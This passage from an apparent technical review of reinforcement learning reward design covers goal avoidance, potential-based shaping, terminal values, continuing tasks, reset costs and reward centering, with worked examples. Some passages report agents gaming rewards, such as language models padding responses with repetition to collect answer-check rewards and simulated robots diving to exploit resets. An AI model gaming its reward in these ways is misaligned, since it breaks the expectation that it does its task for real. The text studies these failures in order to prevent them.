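A separate rule against repetition is stricter. Three identical tool calls halve the reward and four reduce it to zero, even if the task succeeds. This stops an agent from repeating a call forever, but the agent also gets no reward if the fourth attempt works.

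Some of the training tasks were impossible because every useful tool was blocked. Chen and colleagues didn't reward agents for recognising this, because doing so could have encouraged agents to stop early on solvable tasks. They also planned to end training if agents kept passing on too many cases. The share of cases passed on rose from 23.7% before the impossible tasks appeared to 33.3% afterwards. The impossible tasks made up 10% and later 25% of the total, so the rise alone doesn't show that agents were quitting early.

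Other results suggest that the trained agent did not learn to quit early. Given notes on which tools tend to recover, it solved 63.9% of tasks when the tools worked, about the same as the original model's 64.3%. When tools failed and the agent had no added alternatives, it took an average of 13.4 steps, compared with 10.3 for the original. But these results come from the whole recipe, and Chen and colleagues do not compare it with the same training without the discount.

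Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, limit both turns and actions. Their agents carry out tasks across several services, such as booking a restaurant to fit a flight's arrival time, and the reward depends on automatic checks of the tools' output and the final state of each service. In some tasks, the agent can ask a simulated user up to three questions. These count toward the turn limit but not the action limit, so asking for missing information doesn't reduce the number of bookings the agent can make.

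The trained agents did not generally learn to stop after short tasks. Their training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, but over the first four stages of training, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also got better at tasks that needed 24 to 28 calls. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse at these longer tasks late in training. In a separate comparison, an agent trained across services completed the required later steps in 33.3% of cases, compared with 23.3% for the original model. These results make widespread early quitting unlikely, but they reflect the choice of tasks as well as the budgets.

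### One reward for the final result

The simplest way to remove the incentive to pad is to reward only the final result and set all earlier rewards to zero. In Pan and colleagues' notation, the sum of rewards over a response then reduces to a single term, R(x, y), where x is the problem and y is the complete response. A response with four steps gets the same reward as one with four hundred if both reach the same answer, and a response that never reaches an answer gets no reward.

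This neither rewards nor penalizes padding. Cheng and colleagues describe a run that combined answer checks with process rewards at double strength. At step 361, long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers began to appear. The answer check gave them full reward, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. The process rewards may have started the repetition, but the answer check did nothing to stop it.

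The larger problem is that rewarding only success can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If an agent fails all 16 attempts at a task, every attempt gets a reward of zero, and GRPO needs differences in reward between attempts. Chen and colleagues report that without partial credit, 38% of their training tasks would have had no variation in reward.

Yang and colleagues had the same problem with terminal tasks. Their first campaign, which rewarded only complete success, raised the original model's score from 43.8% to 47.2%. Another version had already reached 49.4% by learning from examples alone. The later run, which included the test count in the reward, reached 64.0%. It also had a better starting model and different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reward.

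Even a graded reward gives the agent only one score for hundreds of commands. Yang and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the work so far, so that a command gets credit when it leads to a better result than predicted. A critic that started from scratch initially made the learning signal noisier, while one trained beforehand accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in results. But in the experiments with the smaller model, better predictions alone did not raise the agent's reward. The critic cannot learn to predict partial progress if the tests give no credit for it.

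In mathematics, rewarding only the result seems mostly to slow training. Cheng and colleagues' models needed about three times as many training steps without process rewards, but Gao and colleagues' models ended up almost as accurate without them. On long tasks with tools, where complete success is rare at first, a model rewarded only for the result can hardly learn at all. Using the test count as the reward avoids much of this problem without rewarding each step, because it measures how much of the task is done when the agent stops.

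## Changing rewards and ending rules so that finishing pays

Most remedies for goal avoidance keep the division into episodes and change the rewards, the value assigned to the end, or the rule that ends the episode. We can try each one on the charging robot in cell D, one move from its dock, with γ = 0.9 and the earlier rewards of 1.2 points per upright step and 10 for docking. Docking at once is worth 10 points, while never docking is worth 12. A remedy has to make docking worth more than never docking, without making some other ending, such as a fall down the stairs, worth even more.

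### A larger reward for docking

The simplest change is to raise the reward for docking. By the finish-or-never condition, it must exceed 1.2/(1 − γ), which is 12 for the γ = 0.9 used here, 120 for γ = 0.99 and 1,200 for γ = 0.999.

A docking reward just above the threshold may not help much in practice. With a reward of 13, docking at once returns 13, and waiting one step first returns 1.2 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.9. A learner with rough value estimates can easily miss a difference of less than 1%. Each step of delay lowers the return by (1 − γ)B − r, where B is the reward for docking and r is the reward for waiting, so the docking reward would have to be 24 for one step of delay to lower the return by 1.2 points.

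A large reward also makes it more important to detect success correctly. If the program gives 24 points whenever the robot bumps the dock's casing, the robot will learn to bump the casing, and the episode will end with the battery still flat.

A small reward for finishing is enough if the agent can't get positive reward any other way. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer et al., 2025) presents a set of simulated tasks for robots of many shapes. In one task, the robot pushes a block across a line, and the episode ends as soon as the block is over. The robot gets a one-time reward of 1 for success, and the rest of its reward consists of penalties for the block's distance from its goal and for bending joints too far. Finishing is worthwhile at any γ because the robot gains nothing by waiting.

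### A cost for every step

We can even drop the docking reward. If every move gives a reward of −1 and docking ends the episode, then at γ = 0.9 docking from D is worth −1 and never docking is worth −10. Docking is better at every γ above 0, and at γ = 1 the return from never docking falls without limit.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this the minimum-time formulation. They compared it with two common alternatives on a simulated two-jointed arm, which had to bring its fingertip to a target quickly and keep it there:

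- *Guiding reward.* The arm loses points in proportion to its distance from the target and gets 1 point per step inside it. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
- *Contact reward.* The arm gets 1 point per step inside the target and nothing elsewhere. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
- *Minimum time.* The arm loses 1 point per step until its fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed, which ends the episode.

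Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same learning algorithm and settings. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly, and their progress varied more. But once trained, they reached the target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward agents on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward itself.

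This experiment shows that a designer can use minimum-time rewards without getting worse behaviour. It doesn't show that they stop goal avoidance, because the other two designs had no ending for an agent to avoid. Part of the advantage may come from the ending rule. An arm that has to arrive almost at rest is likely to stay where it is, whereas agents trained with the other two rewards had trouble stopping at the target.

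The main drawback is that every step gives the same reward until the agent first succeeds. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained, random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and this count predicted how well training went. They suggest aiming for at least ten successes. The time limit affects the count, because an agent with too much time can get stuck in uninformative situations. One real robot arm averaged about 13 successes with limits of three or six seconds, but only about eight with 30 seconds.

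They then trained four real robots from camera images. One, a small wheeled robot, learned to find its charger from about 4.4 hours of experience. The other three needed little more than an hour each. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for choosing practice goals, uses the same kind of reward, giving −1 for every step outside the goal and ending the episode when the agent gets there.

Discounting can make long routes of different lengths almost equal in value. At γ = 0.9, a route of 50 moves is worth −9.95 and one of 100 moves is worth −9.9997, so the agent gains almost nothing by taking the shorter one.

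The more serious risk arises when failure also ends the episode. The robot beside the stairwell, for example, lost less reward by falling than by driving to its dock. The designer can add a penalty for falling, but it has to be large enough to make falling worse than the longest route the robot might face. A penalty of 1/(1 − γ) is always enough, because the discounted step penalties never add up to more than that, even if the robot wanders forever.

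Vasan and colleagues' treatment of time limits suggests another solution. When the arm runs out of time, the program moves it to a new starting position, subtracts points for the time the reset takes, and continues the episode with the same target. Three timeouts of 100 steps, with 20 points subtracted for each reset, followed by success after 25 more steps, give a return of −385. If the program handled falls in the same way, a robot that fell would lose points for the fall and the reset and still have to reach the dock, so it would gain nothing by falling.

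### Guidance that cancels around a loop

A cost per step gives the robot no hints on the way to the dock. Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, and the circling bicycle showed how this can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged if they have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The **potential**, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for each step is the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that extra rewards of any other form can change the best policy in some environments.

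Without discounting, it is easy to see why a loop earns nothing. If the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀, its extra rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

With discounting, the same cancellation over T steps leaves only the two ends:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single moves in a loop can still bring positive extra rewards. But the agent can't raise the total extra reward by looping.

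Suppose the robot gets 10 points for docking and nothing for any other move. The designer gives cells A to D potentials of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the dock a potential of 0.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 4 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 3 | 3 |
| D to dock | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| D back to C | 0 | 0.9 × 15 − 20 = −6.5 | −6.5 |

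The −10 for docking is correct, though it looks like a mistake. From D, docking gives a return of −10 and never docking gives −20, so docking is better by 10 points, the same difference as without shaping.

For the same reason, shaping can't repair a task reward that already favours waiting. If the robot still gets 1.2 points per upright step, these potentials make docking from D worth 10 − 20 = −10 and never docking worth 12 − 20 = −8, so never docking is still 2 points better. The designer has to change the reward for waiting.

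### Why the potential must be zero at every ending

In a task with episodes, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and its size depends on where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) showed that this can change the best policy, and that setting the potential to zero at every terminal state prevents the change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added.

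Suppose a stairwell is beside cell C and one move from the dock. A designer who bases the potential on distance gives the stairwell 20 points, the same as D, but correctly sets the dock's potential to zero. From C, docking takes two moves and is worth 3 − 0.9 × 10 = −6. Falling down the stairwell is worth 0.9 × 20 − 15 = 3, so the robot falls. If the designer also sets the stairwell's potential to zero, falling is worth −15 and docking is better by 9 points, as it would be without shaping.

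The opposite error makes the agent avoid its goal. If the dock has a potential of −25, docking from D is worth 10 − 0.9 × 25 − 20 = −32.5, while never docking is still worth −20. A program that scores camera images might produce such a potential by rating the dark inside of the dock very badly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets the potential from a model that processes images and text. The potential doesn't need to be accurate, but it must be zero at terminal states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which deals with rewards that encourage exploration, likewise sets the potential to zero at the last step of each episode.

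The drawback of setting the potential to zero at the end is that every episode from A that ends without docking totals −5, whether the robot stopped beside the dock or at the other end of the room. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at terminal states, which speeds up learning but gives up the guarantee of an unchanged policy. That may be reasonable if someone checks the final policy against the original reward.

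The potential can also change during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the cancellation still works if each move uses the potential that was current when the agent left one state and the potential that was current when it entered the next state. The cancellation can fail if the program later reuses a stored move and updates only one of these two potentials.

### A different value after the end

A designer can also set the value after an ending to a number other than the usual zero. If V is the value after docking, docking is worth 10 + 0.9V, so the robot docks when V is more than about 2.2.

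This has the same effect as a larger docking reward, but there is a convenient way to choose the number. Imagine that the docked robot goes on earning 1.2 points per step forever, as much as it earns by waiting. Then V = 1.2/(1 − γ), and docking is better than never docking if

B + γr/(1 − γ) > r/(1 − γ), which simplifies to B > r.

The discount factor has dropped out. Any docking reward above 1.2 is enough, and the designer can change γ without upsetting the balance.

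The program must give this value only to successes. If it also gave it to falls, a fall would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 12 for staying upright forever. A fall used to cost the robot 12 points and would now cost only 1.2, so the robot would have little reason to be careful. (The learned absorbing-state reward in imitation learning had a similar weakness.)

Kobayashi's remedy for the pendulums that learned to fail quickly instead makes endings less attractive. Suppose the value after every ending is −20. A fall from D is then worth −18 instead of 0, which discourages falling. But docking is worth 10 − 18 = −8 instead of 10, while waiting forever is still worth 12. The robot would finish only if the docking reward exceeded 30.

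Kobayashi's actual rule takes the target the algorithm would use in mid-episode, r + γV(s′), and subtracts a correction that is never negative, rather than using a fixed number. The correction is smaller when the agent's situation is hardly changing at the end.

In the minimum-time version of the grid, a robot that wanders forever estimates every state at about −10. If the learning program makes the same estimate for a fallen robot, the target for a fall is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, instead of the −1 it would be with the usual zero after the ending. The correction is then zero, and the robot can no longer escape the penalties by falling. But if the program also estimates the docked state at −10, the target for docking is −10 too, and the robot no longer has a reason to dock.

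The rule worked well on tasks where an episode ended because the agent had failed. On the double pendulum with all negative rewards, it raised the two algorithms' scores from about 36 to about 6,000 and 8,100. In the second simulator, the scores rose from about 140 to 6,600 and 9,100. On the real robot, only this rule produced the synchronised swinging.

Kobayashi recognises that an agent may pass up a success if the value after it is too low, but he considers this tolerable because the agent may go on to find a better solution. When the purpose of a task is to finish it, passing up success is the fault we are trying to remove. His clearest gains come from tasks that end in failure, so they give no reason to use the rule where success ends the episode. He also suggests that later versions of the rule treat different kinds of ending differently.

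### Letting the episode run on

A designer can also let the episode continue after the robot docks. The episode then lasts a fixed number of steps, and the robot earns a reward for every step it spends on the dock. If the episode is long enough, a reward of 2 points per docked step makes docking worth about 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 12 for waiting elsewhere. Staying docked is better than waiting whenever it gives a higher reward per step, whatever the value of γ.

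The designer should reward the robot for being on the dock rather than for arriving. If the robot also gets 10 points each time it arrives, docking once and staying there is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Repeatedly docking and backing out is worth about 58, so the designer has replaced goal avoidance with a new positive circuit.

*AnyBody* uses this rule for its other task, in which a robot moves the tip of its arm to a given point. Episodes have a fixed length, and the robot loses points for distance from the goal and gets 1 point for every step near it. Parakh and colleagues end the pushing task at success because a block that has crossed the line is easy to detect and the robot can stop there. An arm that reaches its goal is often still moving, so they continue the episode to reward the robot for holding its position.

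Letting an episode continue after the agent reaches its goal makes the returns harder to predict. In *AnyBody*, an arm's returns rose sharply once it learned to stay at its goal, which disrupted the value estimates. Parakh and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for the predicted returns and made the value estimates change more slowly. Together, these changes roughly quadrupled one type of agent's score on the robots it had trained with.

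Vasan and colleagues' contact reward is another rule of this kind. Their agents learned faster with it than with the minimum-time reward, but ended up reaching the target more slowly. So an agent may still be slow to reach the target even when it has no ending to avoid. With 1,000 steps available, an agent that arrives 20 steps late loses only a small part of its total reward.

### Requiring a stay at the goal

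Some agents rush to the goal and then lose control, because nothing that happens after the episode ends affects their reward. A designer can prevent this by requiring the agent to stay at the goal for several steps before the episode ends.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues tested such a rule in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent learns to predict how long it will take to begin a stay of k consecutive steps at the goal, and chooses actions that make this time short. In effect, it loses 1 point for every step before the stay begins. If k is 3, a charging robot that docks at once and stays loses no points, while one that docks at once, leaves after two steps and then comes back to stay loses 3.

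With k = 1, touching the goal is enough. A simulated humanoid with a large neural network reached its target in every episode, but it threw itself forward at full speed, fell over on arrival, and spent almost none of the 1,000 steps at the goal. With k = 32, it slowed down as it approached and stayed there for nearly 600 steps. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target showed the same pattern. With k = 1, it hit the cube so hard that the cube flew past the target. With k = 20, it got the cube to the target and kept it there.

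Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time an agent spends at the goal:

expected time at goal ≥ (1 − p)(H − T).

H is the length of the episode, T is the average number of steps before the stay begins (counted as H if it never does), and p is the highest chance, at any later step, that the agent has left the goal. In tests with a smaller network, p was about 1 for both robots at k = 1. For the arm, it fell to 0.30 at k = 4 and almost zero at k = 32. For the humanoid, which has to balance constantly, it was still close to 1 at k = 8 and 0.43 at k = 32. The right length of stay therefore depends on how hard staying at the goal is. A simulated four-legged ant needed no such rule, because it could overshoot the target, turn round and come back.

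If the stay is too long, an untrained agent may never complete one. The charging dock is in a corner, so a robot moving at random drives into a wall half the time and stays put. Its chance of completing a 20-step stay is about one in 524,000 each time it docks. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues reduce this problem by using sequences of states the agent has already passed through as practice goals, so it has successes to learn from long before it can stand still.

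A required stay doesn't combine well with a reward for being at the goal. Suppose the robot gets 2 points for each step at the dock, and the episode ends after three consecutive steps there. Staying for all three steps gives a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. If the robot instead leaves after two steps each time and then comes back, it never completes a stay and its return is about 17.6, so it avoids the third consecutive step at the dock rather than the dock itself.

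### Keeping a policy that reaches the goal

Engineers can often write a simple controller that reaches the goal, though not in the best way. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, use such a controller to make sure a learning agent also reaches the goal.

The agent's critic estimates the value of each state. At every step, the program tries to update the critic so that the value of the current state exceeds the value at the last successful update by at least a fixed amount. If the update succeeds, the learned policy chooses the next action. If the update fails, the simple controller usually chooses. The learned policy still sometimes chooses, but with a probability that shrinks at every step.

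The critic's values can't rise above zero, so the learned policy eventually stops getting turns. If the value at cell A is −8 and each successful update must raise it by 0.5, there can be at most 16 successful updates. If the chance of an extra turn starts at 0.9 and falls by 10% at every step, there are fewer than 10 extra turns on average. After that, the simple controller makes all the moves and takes the robot to the dock. Osinenko and colleagues prove that if the controller alone reaches the goal with a certain probability, the combined agent does so with at least the same probability.

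Switching between policies requires care because two policies that each reach a goal may fail when combined. If one goes left around an obstacle and the other goes right, a robot that alternates between them may never get past it.

The proof guarantees only that the agent eventually reaches the goal, and the episode may end before then. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* and recommend making early training episodes noticeably longer than the controller's usual time plus the expected number of extra turns.

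In tests on six control problems, Osinenko and colleagues' agent learned much faster than six standard algorithms and ended with equal or better returns. When balancing an inverted pendulum, it came close to the best performance in far fewer than 20,000 steps, while a standard algorithm took about 80,000. But the rewards in these problems penalised distance from the goal, so the agent already earned more reward by finishing. The experiments don't test the method on problems where an agent earns more by staying away.

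Such an agent would reach the goal during training because the controller took over, but the reward would still favour waiting. In the grid, the learned policy could loop beside the dock until its turns ran out, and if someone then removed the controller, it might loop forever.

Bolychev and colleagues remove the controller gradually, until the network acts alone. Their agents reached the goal more often than those trained with the other methods they tested, including after the controller was removed. They also prove a lower limit on the network's chance of reaching the goal, which depends on how closely its path follows the one it took with the controller's help. If the network loops where the controller would dock, the two paths are far apart and the limit is very low.

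### Conditions and likely failures

In the table, r is the reward per step for waiting, B is the reward for finishing, V is the value after success, and c is the reward per step for staying at the goal.

| Remedy | Condition for success | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward for finishing | B is well above r/(1 − γ) | A higher γ brings goal avoidance back, and a false success pays as much as a real one |
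| Cost for every step | Only success ends the episode, or failure costs more than the longest route | The agent fails quickly, or never finds the goal |
| Potential-based shaping | The task reward already favours finishing, and the potential is zero at every terminal state | Leftover potential attracts the agent to a failure or repels it from the goal |
| Positive value after success | B + γV is above r/(1 − γ), and failures don't receive V | Failures become cheap if the program confuses them with successes |
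| Low value after every ending | Every ending is a failure | The agent avoids success more strongly |
| Episode runs on after success | c is above r, with no separate reward for each arrival | The agent arrives late, or leaves and returns to collect arrival rewards |
| Required stay at the goal | Every step before the stay has a cost, and the agent can discover a long enough stay | The agent touches the goal and falls, or never completes a stay |
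| Fallback controller | The controller reaches the goal, and the episode leaves time for it | The agent goes back to waiting when the controller is gone |

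## Continuing tasks and what they fix

The remedies so far keep the episode's ending and change the rewards around it. A designer can instead make the task continuing, so that the agent starts again after reaching the goal and the rewards from later trips still count.

In the earlier example, the robot in cell D received 1.2 points for each upright step and 10 for docking, with γ = 0.9. In the episodic task, docking at once was worth 10 and never docking was worth 12. In the continuing task, docking returns the robot to cell A, where it earns 1.2 on each of three moves and 10 on the fourth, and then the cycle repeats. The value of A satisfies V = 10.54 + 0.9⁴V, so V is about 30.7. Docking from D is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 30.7, or about 37.6, while never docking is still worth 12. The rewards are the same in both tasks, but docking now leads back to A instead of to a terminal state with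 a value of zero.

After the conversion, adding a constant to every reward also no longer changes which policy is best. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, because no policy can make an endless stream of rewards longer or shorter. So we can subtract 1.2 from all the robot's rewards. Upright steps then earn nothing and docking earns 8.8, so the robot should dock as often as it can. By the same reasoning, any docking reward above 1.2 is enough to make this the best policy, whatever the value of γ.

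In the episodic task with a penalty of 1 per move, adding 2 points to every reward made a 20-move route to the dock better than a 4-move route. If the trips repeat forever, the 4-move route earns an average of 1.75 points per move and the 20-move route loses an average of 0.45. Adding 2 raises these averages to 3.75 and 1.55, so the short route is still best.

### The trip has to beat the loop on average

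In a continuing task, we can compare policies by their **average reward**, the reward per step over a very long time:

r(π) = lim (1/T) × E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ] as T grows without limit.

Suppose a trip to the goal takes n steps, pays s points per step and ends with a bonus of B. Repeating it earns an average of s + B/n. If a loop along the way pays ℓ per step, the agent should keep finishing when

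s + B/n > ℓ, or B > n(ℓ − s).

A 20-step trip that gives 0.1 per step plus a bonus of 10 yields 12 points, an average of 0.6 per step, which is better than a loop that gives 0.5 per step. With a bonus of 5, the trip averages only 0.35, so the loop is better. The bonus has to exceed 8 for the trip to be the better choice. In the episodic version, an agent standing beside the goal would need a bonus of about 50 to give up the same loop at γ = 0.99, and about 500 at γ = 0.999.

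So the conversion removes the penalty for ending, but an agent can still prefer a loop that yields more reward per step than the task. The bonus needed to prevent this grows with the length of the trip, because the agent collects it less often. For a 200-step trip, it would have to exceed 80. Time spent on resets also lowers the trip's average reward. If a person needs ten steps to carry the robot back to its start, and the robot earns nothing meanwhile, the trip with a bonus of 10 averages 12/30 = 0.4 per step, so the agent prefers the loop after all.

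Most algorithms maximise discounted reward, not average reward, and the two objectives can favour different behaviour. Suppose the agent can enter the loop at the start of the 20-step trip with a bonus of 10. At γ = 0.9, repeating the trip forever is worth 2.5 and looping forever is worth 5, because the bonus is too far away to matter much. At γ = 0.99, the trips are worth 55.4 and the loop 50. The better choice changes from the loop to the trips between γ = 0.97 and γ = 0.98.

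A higher γ gives the agent more reason to avoid its goal in an episodic task, but more reason to reach it in a continuing one. Knox and Stone's far-sighted frogs fit this pattern, reaching the water much more reliably when the task was continuing. Wan and colleagues cite a proof that once γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is best under discounting also has the highest average reward.

### An arm that would do better by hovering

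Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, made a continuing version of a standard task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. The original reward at each step is minus the distance to the target. In their version, the target moves to a new place only after the fingertip has reached it and almost stopped.

With the original reward, the arm would score higher by hovering near one target forever than by reaching one target after another. Suppose it loses 0.02 points per step while hovering 2 centimetres away. If it reaches the target, the next one appears, say, 20 centimetres away, and the arm loses an average of about 0.1 points per step over a 20-step journey.

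This would be goal avoidance in a task that never ends. It would happen because the reward measures how near the arm is, and success increases the distance. By the condition above, a bonus of more than 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 points per success would be enough to prevent it in this example. Farrahi and Mahmood instead removed the distance reward and gave 100 points for each target reached. They foresaw the problem and changed the reward before training, so their experiments don't show an arm that learned to hover.

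### Falling becomes cheap as well

Converting the task to a continuing one removes the penalty for every ending, including those the designer wanted the agent to avoid. In the usual Hopper task, when the one-legged robot falls, it loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. In a continuing version, the robot falls, returns to its standing start position and keeps collecting reward.

Farrahi and Mahmood observed the result with a continuing version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as good results. Hopper's reward is 1 point for each step without a fall, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for large movements. The continuing agent got a higher average reward than the episodic one in most runs. But it collected fewer than 1,000 points between resets, about what a robot gets by standing still until the time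 limit. It had learned to dive forward, fall, and let the reset put it back on its feet, because diving is faster than hopping.

They removed the constant point per step, which has almost no effect on average reward because the robot gets it on nearly every step whatever it does, and subtracted 500 points for each fall. The continuing agent then performed as well as the episodic one by the original measure. The same changes worked for three other walking robots, with penalties of 50 or 100 points, and the results depended less on γ than in the episodic versions.

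If a dive lasts 50 steps and earns 1 point more per step than hopping, the penalty for a fall must exceed 50 points to make diving worse. The designer has to set this penalty in a continuing task, whereas in an episodic task the lost future reward automatically acts as the penalty, and its size depends on γ.

Wan and colleagues studied this penalty in five simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. A fall or flip led to a reset and a 10-point penalty in the continuing tasks, and ended the episode in the episodic versions. The researchers ran the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing tasks. In most cases, the policies from continuing training earned more per step but were reset more often. The clearest example is the humanoid robot. After continuing training with SAC, it earned 8.0 points per step and was reset about 164 times, compared with 6.2 points and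 one or two resets after episodic training.

Raising the cost of a reset from 1 point to 100 changed the humanoid's behaviour a great deal. These are the results for four common learning algorithms, with the cost itself left out of the reward:

| Algorithm | Resets at cost 1 | Resets at cost 100 | Reward per step at cost 1 | Reward per step at cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 338 | 76 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
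| TD3 | 275 | 6 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| SAC | 215 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| PPO | 202 | 112 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

With SAC, the robot almost stopped falling and performed no worse, and with TD3 it even moved better. An agent that already maximised its reward could not gain from a reset cost that doesn't count in its score, so the cost must also have helped TD3 to learn. Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is partly a setting to tune, not only a description of the task. However, a simulated ant trained with TD3 earned 6.9 points per step at the low cost and only 4.3 at the high one.

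Farrahi and Mahmood treat the diving as a fault, while Wan and colleagues see an advantage in letting a robot fall when the reward is worth it. Both can be right, because a fall does no harm in a simulator, but with a real robot the designer has to account for repairs and the time someone spends standing it back up.

### Letting the agent decide when to reset

A designer can let the agent request a reset instead of fixing the conditions for one. Wan and colleagues removed the automatic resets from the same five tasks and gave the agent an extra output, the probability of resetting on each step. In principle this is better, because the agent can skip unnecessary resets and request one when it is stuck.

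In many cases, agents that controlled their own resets did about as well as those with automatic resets, and PPO did better on two robots. But all four algorithms did considerably worse on the humanoid, where the DDPG agent ended up worse than random movement with automatic resets. An agent that controls its resets has to learn that a robot lying on its back will get no more reward, whereas an automatic reset steps in before the agent has to deal with that situation. Controlling resets also makes exploration harder. If an untrained agent picks its reset probability at random, it resets about every second step and never gets far from its starting position, so Wan and colleagues had to bias early training towards rare resets.

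### Constants are harmless in theory only

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy of a continuing task unchanged, but it can stop an agent from finding that policy. When Wan and colleagues added 100 points to every reward, almost every combination of algorithm and task did much worse. On the humanoid task with automatic resets, three of the four algorithms did worse than random movement. At γ = 0.99, the extra 100 points add 10,000 to the value of every state, and the network has to detect differences of a few points on top of that.

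The same thing happens on a smaller scale without any added constant, because a high discount factor inflates all values. This matters here, since continuing tasks often need a high γ to make distant goals worthwhile. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example with three states, A, B and C, that the agent visits in turn. The move from A to B earns 3 points and the others earn nothing, so the average is 1 per step:

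| Values at γ = 0.99 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| After subtracting 1/(1 − γ) = 100 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

All the information about which state is better is in the second row. **Reward centering** learns that row directly, by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward. The program computes the error

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

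and uses it to adjust both V(s) and R̄. If rewards keep turning out better than predicted, both estimates rise.

Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queue of jobs, where the agent accepts or rejects each job based on its priority and the number of free servers. At γ = 0.999, the ordinary agent's typical values were around 1,434, and the centered agent's were around 0.5. Moving γ closer to 1 made the ordinary agent do worse, and adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed its behavior, but neither change harmed the centered agent.

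On their larger tasks, Wan and colleagues found that centering removed all of the harm from added constants but only part of the harm from a high γ. On simulated robots, it improved the four algorithms' scores by averages of 9% to 158%. The 158% was for SAC and came almost entirely from one swimming robot. Without that task, SAC's average gain was about 7%, which is closer to what a designer should expect.

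Reward centering is safe only after the episodic task has been converted to a continuing one. Naik and colleagues point out that in an episodic grid, centering would cancel a penalty of 1 per step and leave the agent with no reason to finish.

### Why learning without resets often fails

A continuing task can keep its resets, but many real environments have none, and removing them usually makes learning much harder. Wan and colleagues trained the four algorithms on five robot tasks without resets, ten times each, for 3 million steps. On three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. Occasional random resets helped greatly on these three but made almost no difference in a task where a robot pushed an object, because the task already moved the object to a new place every 100 steps.

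The agents failed in two ways. Some got trapped, like a humanoid that had to stand up from the floor but stayed in nearly the same low position for long periods. It could have moved, and a reset would have freed it. Others wandered too far, like the swimming robot described earlier, whose joint angle kept drifting to unfamiliar values. To test this second explanation, Wan and colleagues converted the angles so that the number returned to its starting value after a full turn. This didn't affect the robot's movements, yet three of the algorithms improved their margin over random behaviour by between 347% and 1,608% without any resets.

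Farrahi and Mahmood found the trapped kind of failure in their arm. With a reset every 50 steps, it learned to reach targets. Without resets, it learned much more slowly or not at all in most of ten runs, and it often sat still or pressed against the limit of its joint. Their experiments suggest that the value estimates cause this. The arm moved around and reached targets when the program replaced these estimates with new random ones on every step, but it soon settled in one place when the program kept a single fixed set of random estimates. A large difference between the estimated values of two places can therefore keep an agent at the one it rates higher, where it gets no experience that would correct the mistake.

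Two changes restored most of the lost performance in simulation. One kept the signals inside the value network on a similar scale. The other made the agent's actions more random whenever its average reward had not risen over the last 100 steps. On a real robot arm that had to keep a ball up on a screen, only the second change worked, and that result comes from a single run of each method. In five other simulated tasks with rare rewards, the agents learned without resets or special changes, though often more slowly.

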